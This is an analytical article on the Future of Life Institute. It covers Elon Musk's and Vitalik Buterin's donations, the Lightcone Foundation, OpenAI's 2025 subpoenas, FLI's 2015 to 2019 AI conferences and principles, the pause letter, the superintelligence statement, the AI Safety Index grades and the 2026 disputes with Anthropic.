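# The Future of Life Institute's relations with Elon Musk, AI labs and allied organizations

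## Elon Musk as FLI's first large donor, and who has paid for it since

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In its early years FLI mostly brought AI researchers together and funded safety research. Since 2023 it has become better known for opposing the race to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

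Elon Musk paid for FLI's first grant program in 2015, and leaders of the main AI labs came to its early conferences. FLI now refuses money from every AI company, including Musk's, and campaigns for laws to restrain them. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used a lawsuit to look for evidence that Musk was backing its critics, and FLI was among the organizations it questioned.

A board of five directors governs FLI. Tegmark chairs it, and Aguirre is president and chief executive. The German parliament's Lobbyregister entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), still gives their older titles, with Tegmark as president and Aguirre as treasurer. FLI's policy staff and board decide its policy positions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Some directors also work for the organization. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list payroll costs of $470,826 for one board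 member and consulting fees of $333,185 for another.

Press accounts tend to conflate Musk's different roles in relation to FLI. He has been a donor, an adviser and a signatory of open letters. He was not a founder, and there is no public evidence that he has ever had a say in FLI's decisions. The directors control FLI and approve its positions. Donors fund work and advisers lend their names, and perhaps their opinions, but neither role carries a vote, unless a donor attaches conditions to a gift. Signing an open letter indicates agreement with that letter.

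### The 2015 gift and the advisory seat

Musk gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research program after leading AI researchers called, in an open letter, for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the announcement, in which Musk cited the letter to explain the gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". In the first round, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each. FLI describes this as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. Its campaign against the labs began eight years later.

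Musk also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board for a long time. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) still described him as an adviser to FLI in December 2022, alongside the actor Morgan Freeman. There is no known public date for the end of that role. FLI's current pages on funding and decision-making mention Musk only as an early donor and as the owner of a company whose money FLI will not take.

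In the same article, Alexander reported a second gift, which gets much less attention than the first. Musk's private charity, the Musk Foundation, gave FLI $4 million in 2021, according to a tax filing obtained by Bloomberg News. This was about 2.5% of the roughly $160 million the foundation gave to nonprofits that year, and far less than the $55 million it gave St Jude Children's Research Hospital. It brings Musk's known giving to FLI to $14 million.

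Other donors came in between. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* page lists general support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000. These were small grants for Open Philanthropy, which was then one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge as funders, along with the Musk Foundation.

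### Buterin's donation and the Lightcone Foundation

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million. Musk's $10 million is about 1.5% of that. Buterin attached no conditions and, according to FLI, has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

The $665.8 million is a valuation, and a large holding of a volatile cryptocurrency can fetch much less than its quoted price once the owner starts to sell. FLI's published accounts for 2022 and later do not give the sale proceeds. The nearest figure is in its financial statement for 2022 and 2023, which lists net assets of $537.1 million at the start of 2022. This is only a rough guide to what the gift fetched, since FLI had other money and had been spending during 2021. FLI held $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022, so it had sold or passed on nearly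 all of the cryptocurrency by then.

Most of the fortune left FLI's books within a year. During 2022 FLI made grants of $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on its investments, and it ended the year with net assets of $11.6 million. One of those grants went to the Lightcone Foundation, which now pays for nearly everything FLI does. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, which draws on tax filings, records a grant of $162,587,667 to establish the foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but FLI's grants to all recipients that year came to $26.7 million, so the year must be 2022. Siviq, another site that compiles nonprofit filings, shows Lightcone with revenue of $163.3 million in 2022 and net assets of $147.7 million.

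Lightcone is legally separate from FLI but closely related to it, and FLI's executive director sits on its board. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838, which the German register lists as an unrestricted donation. FLI's auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of the year's revenue. FLI was mostly drawing on a reserve that it had set up itself, almost certainly with what was left of Buterin's gift, so the 99% figure doesn't show extreme dependence on an outside patron. FLI says that part of the gift "serves as an endowment".

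The arrangement protects FLI from pressure by current donors, though perhaps not for long at the present rate of spending. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024, and more than half of the 2025 total went to grants. The $147.7 million Lightcone had at the end of 2022 would cover a little over three years of FLI's spending at the 2025 level, ignoring investment returns and any other spending by Lightcone. Musk's 2015 gift would have covered about 22% of FLI's spending in 2025, or less than three months.

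### How much Musk could have given since 2021

The accounts also limit how large any later gifts from Musk could have been. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's statement for 2022 and 2023, its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 and the 2025 accounts. The last column shows what remains each year after subtracting the largest item.

| Year | Total spending | Total contributions | Largest item | Everything else |
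|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $21,898 | none listed | $21,898 |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 in donated investments | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 in donated investments | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 from Lightcone | $36,821 |

In 2022 all donors together gave FLI less than $22,000, so Musk cannot have given it a significant sum that year. The same is true of 2025, when everyone other than Lightcone gave less than $37,000.

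The two years in between are less clear, because FLI's cash flow statement doesn't name the donor of the investments. Lightcone is the most likely source, given what it did in 2025, and there is some further support for 2023. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI put its income for that year at $624,714, exactly the remainder in the table, and that Buterin's donation covered the rest of the operating deficit. FLI evidently did not count the $4.25 million in investments as new income, which makes sense if the money came from its own reserve.

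InfluenceWatch adds that a single individual, whom it does not name, gave $600,000 of the 2023 income. Nothing points to Musk, but the published figures do not exclude him. He could also have given through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for wealthy donors who then recommend grants from them. The donors' names often stay private, and Musk's foundation has routed tens of millions of dollars through accounts of this type. Any hidden gift would still have to fit within the totals above. If the donated investments came from Lightcone, all other donors together gave FLI about $770,000 over the four years, while FLI spent about $80 million even without counting 2022.

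### The rule against AI company money, and the exception for Tallinn

FLI's current policy is to accept no money from large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its *Finances* page names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. SpaceXAI is another name for xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. An older version of FLI's funding page had the same general rule but named no companies, so FLI has since chosen to distance itself explicitly from Musk's company. FLI also takes no government money.

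The rule applies to companies and does not mention their owners or the owners' private foundations. Both of Musk's known gifts came before he founded xAI. Read literally, the policy would not stop FLI from accepting another check from the Musk Foundation. The accounts suggest that FLI has not had to decide whether to take one in recent years, at least not for a large sum.

FLI states on its finances page that Tallinn is the only donor with any influence on its positions. He has given it money in the past and has been a director since the founding. According to the page, he has one of the board's five votes and is bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other four directors. The page does not list the amount he gave. As a donor with a vote, Tallinn has had the kind of influence over FLI that critics tend to attribute to Musk.

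### Is "Musk-backed" a fair description in 2026?

The label spread widely in January 2023, when the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish news site. VICE World News described FLI as a nonprofit that had received millions of dollars from Musk. Tegmark told VICE that FLI had discovered the site's politics during its vetting, three months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn the grant. FLI also called the use of Musk's name in Expo's headline unfair and misleading, saying he was one of many supporters and played no role in its grantmaking.

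There was a reasonable case for the label at that point. Musk had paid for the program that first made FLI important to AI researchers. His foundation had given another $4 million about a year before, and a reporter had described him as an adviser the previous month. Two months later he signed FLI's pause letter, which asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Percentages also understate the importance of a founding gift. The $10 million came when FLI was less than a year old, and FLI might never have attracted a donor like Buterin without the standing it gained from that program.

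But this is an argument about how FLI got started, and "backed" suggests that the support continues. By 2026, Musk had made no known gift for about five years. Buterin's money had become the basis of FLI's budget, and FLI was publicly refusing donations from Musk's company while grading its safety practices along with those of its rivals. Musk did fund FLI's first grant program, but calling FLI "Musk-backed" in 2026 without giving a date misrepresents who pays for it. The label also implies that Musk has some control over FLI, and the evidence for that was thin even in 2023.

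### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had its own reasons to wonder about Musk's influence. He had co-founded the company, fallen out with its leaders and sued over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. In February 2025 he led a bid to take it over. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) called the bid fake and part of a continuing campaign of attacks, and asked the court to stop him. Later that year it sent subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for evidence) to organizations that had criticized the restructuring. At least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving one by October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge. They included FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the youth-led AI policy group Encode.

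The best-documented case is Encode's, because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the demands. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine. The first was for documents about any part Musk had played in creating Encode. The second and third covered coordination and communications with "Musk, any Musk-Affiliated Entity, FLI, Meta Platforms Inc., or Mark Zuckerberg" concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit. OpenAI was therefore treating FLI as a possible channel between Musk and other critics. It had some grounds for asking, since Musk had funded FLI, which had made a grant to Encode.

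Other demands went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked Encode to identify all its funders, with amounts and dates. It also asked for everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance and for all documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, which Encode supported. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received a similar subpoena that did not mention the bill. The Verge found that OpenAI also seemed to be seeking more than links to Musk in many of the other subpoenas.

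Kwon explained in public posts that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit and that its funding was not fully public. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step when an outside group enters a case, and said that requests for "all" documents are standard language that lawyers expect to negotiate down. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with the letter OpenAI sent California's governor about the bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and thezvi both read the letter as an attempt to gut the bill.

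The recipients who replied in public denied any link with Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while legislators were still debating the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked about funding from Musk, the answer would have been "man I wish". Calvin conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have claimed good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and its contacts with Musk. That limit seems right, because asking FLI about Musk was reasonable given their history, but a group's correspondence with legislators about a state bill has little to do with whether Musk was funding the group.

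Nothing made public since then shows Musk directing or funding FLI's criticism of OpenAI. Kwon said in October 2025 that the evidence-gathering stage was over and that most of OpenAI's questions to Encode remained unanswered. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk's claims against OpenAI then went to trial, and the jury found against him. The verdict did not decide who was behind the company's critics.

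In a summary of the dispute it has since published, OpenAI accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but does not mention FLI. OpenAI would have had good reason to include proof that Musk was behind one of its most prominent critics, so the omission is some evidence that it had none. That evidence would be stronger if every recipient had handed over its files, but Encode, for one, refused some of the requests. FLI's accounts are better evidence about money, since they make a large gift from Musk after 2021 unlikely. They cannot rule out private conversations between Musk and FLI's leaders, but no one has produced evidence that such conversations shaped what FLI said about OpenAI.

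## Lab leaders at FLI's conferences, 2015 to 2019

FLI held three large conferences on AI between 2015 and 2019. Two future founders of OpenAI attended FLI's first conference, ten years before the company subpoenaed FLI. Staff from the leading labs spoke at all three conferences, and the labs' leaders signed several of the public statements that FLI organized in those years. Cooperation consisted of private discussion, joint drafting and public signatures. The statements were not legally binding, and FLI could not inspect or penalize the labs.

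### San Juan, January 2015

FLI held the first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped organize it. CRASSH, a humanities research center at the same university, described it as a private conference funded by Jaan Tallinn. FLI admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission.

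DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google had bought a year earlier, helped plan the meeting. Its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the scientific organizing committee, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). So did Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, so four of the eleven members worked for Google. Hassabis gave a talk on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Musk and Tallinn both spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass human abilities. Legg was on the panel that followed.

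OpenAI was not founded until December 2015, but two of its founders, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, were in San Juan. The participants' booklet, FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), lists Sutskever as a research scientist at Google. Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI by 2017, attended as a doctoral student. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founder Greg Brockman do not appear in the booklet, the program or the caption of the group photograph.

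### The open letter and its research agenda

An open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated January 11, reported more than 70 signatories, including all three DeepMind founders. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Musk, Sutskever, four DeepMind employees besides the founders, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, among the prominent signatories, but not Altman. FLI now counts 11,251 signatures.

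The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask any company to slow down, publish its safety tests or accept outside oversight, so a lab could sign without changing any of its plans. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not human extinction.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out the research agenda in a longer paper with the same title. The agenda ranged from economics and law to computer security. Its technical part had four headings: verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not still behave badly), security against attack, and control (people's ability to correct a system once it is running). Musk's $10 million gift to FLI, announced soon afterwards, paid for grants on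 problems of this kind.

### Asilomar, January 2017

OpenAI was a year old by the second conference, and both it and DeepMind sent their leaders. The meeting ran from January 5 to 8, 2017, at Asilomar in California, after a workshop where FLI grantees presented their work. The program and attendance list are in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*. DeepMind's Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman spoke. OpenAI's Altman was on a panel about AI and law, and his colleague Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed technical research on a panel with Legg. Sutskever is on the attendance list but not in the program. Musk and Hassabis were on a panel about what would happen if people built human-level AI. Musk and Tallinn were two of the conference's five sponsors.

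The main product was the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 principles for AI research and governance. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the list came about. FLI's staff collected views from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, rewrote some and added others, in several cases producing competing versions of the same principle. FLI then asked all the attendees which versions they supported. At least 90% of them supported each principle on the final list.

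With a threshold that high, a little over a tenth of the attendees could block a principle, which favored wording that almost nobody would object to. The principle on races between labs shows the effect: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't define corner-cutting or specify who would judge it. It also leaves labs free to race as long as they maintain their safety standards. A separate principle opposes an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

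Five of the principles in FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with longer-term issues. One is to avoid assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Another is to place "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The last is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization". A lab could accept that condition while trying to build superintelligence. FLI described the principles as "aspirational goals" in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), though it has since used them to criticize the labs.

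Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle about upper limits but disliked its hint that superhuman AI might be close. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI.

The principles have 5,720 signatures. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever among the signatories. Altman attended Asilomar, but attendance is not evidence of a signature. It also does not show which principles he supported, because the 90% figure describes the attendees as a group.

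### The weapons pledge and the 2019 conference

In July 2018 FLI announced a pledge whose signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so. Such weapons can select and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals. Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed as individuals, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. FLI's announcement did not name OpenAI as a signatory.

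DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that the signatories had not individually made such a promise before. Of the texts FLI organized in these years, the pledge came closest to a real restraint, because an outsider could in principle catch a signatory breaking it. But it covered only one use of AI, so a lab could keep the promise and still build more capable systems as fast as it liked.

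The third conference, back in Puerto Rico in January 2019, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in all kinds of intellectual work. DeepMind and OpenAI sent researchers and policy staff, but none of the lab leaders who had been at Asilomar appears in FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019). The program in Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) includes a talk on racing and cooperation and a panel on how companies could work together, with speakers from DeepMind and the Chinese company Tencent.

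FLI also devoted a session to the questions that had most divided participants in a survey, including "Should we build superintelligence?" The Asilomar Principles had set conditions for developing superintelligence without settling whether anyone should. The conference ended with a vote on which actions to prioritize, and it produced no successor to the principles.

The table shows which conferences the best-known lab figures attended and what they signed. A dash in the letter or pledge column means only that the person is not among the signatories named by FLI or in the press reports above.

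| Person | San Juan 2015 | 2015 letter | Asilomar 2017 | 2018 pledge | Puerto Rico 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | attended | signed | attended | signed | absent |
| Shane Legg | attended | signed | attended | signed | absent |
| Mustafa Suleyman | attended | signed | attended | signed | absent |
| Elon Musk | attended | signed | attended | signed | absent |
| Ilya Sutskever | attended, then at Google | signed | attended | – | absent |
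| Sam Altman | absent | – | attended | – | absent |
| Dario Amodei | absent | – | attended | – | absent |

### Krakovna's post and Tallinn's investments

Two of FLI's five founders had personal ties to the labs. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard when FLI held its first conference. By January 2017 she was working at DeepMind, and the 2019 conference booklet described her as a research scientist there in AI safety. She worked on objective specification, the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what its designers want. While at DeepMind she kept her role at FLI and helped organize its 2017 and 2019 conferences, which discussed how labs like DeepMind should behave.

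Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. He must have invested before January 2014, when Google bought the company, and therefore before FLI was founded. He paid for the 2015 conference, which DeepMind's three founders helped to plan. The conference booklet covers his part in Skype and his philanthropy but omits his ties to DeepMind. FLI included them in the 2019 booklet, which describes him as "a former investor in and director of" DeepMind.

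In May 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. The company's founders were former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had been at Asilomar, and his sister Daniela, who attended the 2019 conference. FLI's rule against accepting money from AI companies does not cover a director's own investments.

### Did the meetings restrain the labs or help start the race?

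In FLI's favor, the conferences arguably made it respectable for AI researchers to work on safety. The first signatories of the 2015 letter included the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The society's journal, *AI Magazine* (2015), printed both the letter and the research agenda. Some researchers FLI funded later did safety work at the labs. Ramana Kumar, for example, presented FLI-funded work at the 2017 workshop while at an Australian research agency, and by 2019 was working on AGI safety at DeepMind.

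The labs might well have hired safety researchers without FLI's conferences. The association had run its own panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, as mentioned in the letter. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines before co-founding DeepMind. Still, a young researcher in 2015 could point to a letter signed by the leaders of the field, and the grants paid for work that had few other sources of money. I think FLI probably sped up the growth of safety research, though nobody can say by how much.

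Much less evidence supports the claim that the meetings restrained the labs. No lab is known to have delayed or canceled a system because of the Asilomar Principles. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, recites all 23 principles, but this shows interest among legislators, not a change in any lab's behavior.

The opposing case is that FLI brought together the people and money for rival labs. Musk and Sutskever were both in San Juan, and by the end of the year both were founders of OpenAI. Musk played a key part in recruiting Sutskever, according to Fortune (2023), and the fight over him helped end Musk's friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page. The conference quite possibly helped Musk and Sutskever get to know each other.

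OpenAI was founded after the San Juan conference, but most of what is known about its origins points to other causes. Altman, who was not in San Juan, emailed Musk on May 25, 2015, to say that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that he therefore thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI's published correspondence shows that by November the plan was for a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever. Altman had pursued Sutskever himself, and later said that he "stalked" him to get him to join (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*). Musk had the money and the contacts to recruit a Google researcher without FLI's help.

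The conferences could also have contributed to the race by persuading ambitious people that human-level AI was worth building. This is more plausible for the younger researchers, some of whom went on to work at the labs, than for the main figures. DeepMind's founders had started their company years earlier, and Musk was already speaking publicly about the dangers of advanced AI before he came to San Juan. The younger researchers' safety work may have made AI less dangerous, but it also gave the labs skilled staff and a better reputation. The evidence is not enough to tell which effect was larger.

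The charge that FLI started the race is therefore weak. A fairer criticism is that FLI had the leaders of both labs together at Asilomar, when OpenAI was barely a year old, and got only a principle on racing that neither lab could clearly be shown to have broken. FLI might not have been able to get more, since the labs could have refused to sign anything stricter.

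## FLI as a public critic of the labs since 2023

FLI opened its campaign against the labs by citing the Asilomar Principles, which Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk had signed. FLI's open letter of March 22, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), repeated the principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". It said that this was not happening and that the labs were in an "out-of-control race".

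### The pause letter

The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not agree on one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Work on existing systems could continue.

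The call for government action was new in FLI's statements on AI research, but the letter addressed the labs first. In support, it quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also named Bengio and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, among the signatories. Musk's signature led some people to suspect an attempt to slow down a competitor. Tegmark called that idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no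 role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI now counts 31,810 signatures.

### The replies from the labs and from other critics

No lab paused. FLI believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. In public, the labs were less supportive. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn it was helpful that people were starting to debate different approaches to safety, but took no position on the pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. In April he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he did not promise to keep to that schedule, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

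In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", but not for any change to the labs' plans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a serious argument about technical research, but it does not address the letter's other purpose, which was to give governments time to set up regulators and audits.

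Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong dangers. The letter's first citation was to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded with a joint statement. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. A summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of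 us don't have."

FLI replied that the two concerns were compatible and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The letter does mention propaganda and job losses, and it asks for legal liability when AI causes harm. But the critics were right about its central demand, the pause, which would have applied only to models not yet trained. FLI confirmed that systems already on the market could stay in use. Even if every lab had complied, the pause would have done nothing about bias or misinformation from GPT-4.

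Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected on Twitter that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI went further on October 22, 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

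Unlike a six-month pause, this ban would continue until its opponents had persuaded both scientists and the public. The statement does not specify who would judge whether they had succeeded, so the ban could last indefinitely. FLI had also moved away from its Asilomar principles, which allowed people to build superintelligence as long as it benefited all humanity.

None of the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta signed the statement when it came out, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, an article from the newsletter The Rundown AI reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse. That includes Musk, who had signed the pause letter. Some of the labs' researchers did sign, including Leo Gao of OpenAI and, according to FLI's newsletter, others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The statement has since reached 134,015 signatures.

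### How the AI Safety Index works

Since late 2024 FLI has also published the *AI Safety Index*, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. The fourth edition, released in July 2026, covers nine companies.

FLI first chose 37 indicators, each a specific practice or outcome, and grouped them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Two indicators were new, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. FLI then chose the companies, mainly by how capable their models were, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

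FLI's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and emailed the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing policies. They gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including Russell, the AI researcher David Krueger and the president of Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against an absolute standard. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

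| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | no |
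| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | no |

An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero. Six of the nine companies failed the existential safety domain, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the results of its danger tests to decisions about releasing a model. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time, and answering it is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the reviewers weighted those ten equally, full marks for answering would have added about 0.07 points to xAI's overall score. That would have been enough to turn its F into a D-, but not to lift it out of seventh place. The survey answers also serve as evidence in other domains, so not replying may have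 cost xAI somewhat more.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, so FLI is grading companies partly on whether they support its campaign. This probably affects the ranking little, since none of the leaders of the five big American labs signed when the statement came out.

The survey is the clearest remaining form of cooperation between FLI and the labs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, and FLI published their answers. The companies have an interest in replying, because the reviewers would otherwise have only public information. Some have also disputed particular findings. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, for example, deny the US government's allegations that they have military ties.

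FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. A company may therefore get a worse grade than it deserves if it keeps good practices private, or a better one if it overstates what it does. Because the individual grades are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether one unusually harsh reviewer lowered an average.

FLI chose the reviewers, and some of them share its views. Russell, for instance, advised on the pause letter and signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A strict panel would tend to mark every company down, so the ranking is more reliable than the letter grades.

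### Praise and condemnation of Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's relations with FLI changed sharply over nine months. In February 2026 the company refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its AI model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. In FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark wrote, "we highly commend Anthropic, OpenAI and leading researchers" for defending limits on both. He added that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked legislators to put the limits into law.

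In July the index ranked Anthropic first, but its reviewers criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the US campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The limit Tegmark had praised concerned killing without meaningful human control, so it did not rule out uses of this kind.

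On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The last sentence begins, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and we must reject its reckless attempt". Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI's chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, signed it, as did Krueger, who had helped grade AI companies for FLI that summer. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is not listed as a signatory.

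CAIS, not FLI, organized the statement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. FLI's press release, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes a sentence about curbing "Anthropic’s political influence" that does not appear on that website. FLI may have been working from an earlier draft.

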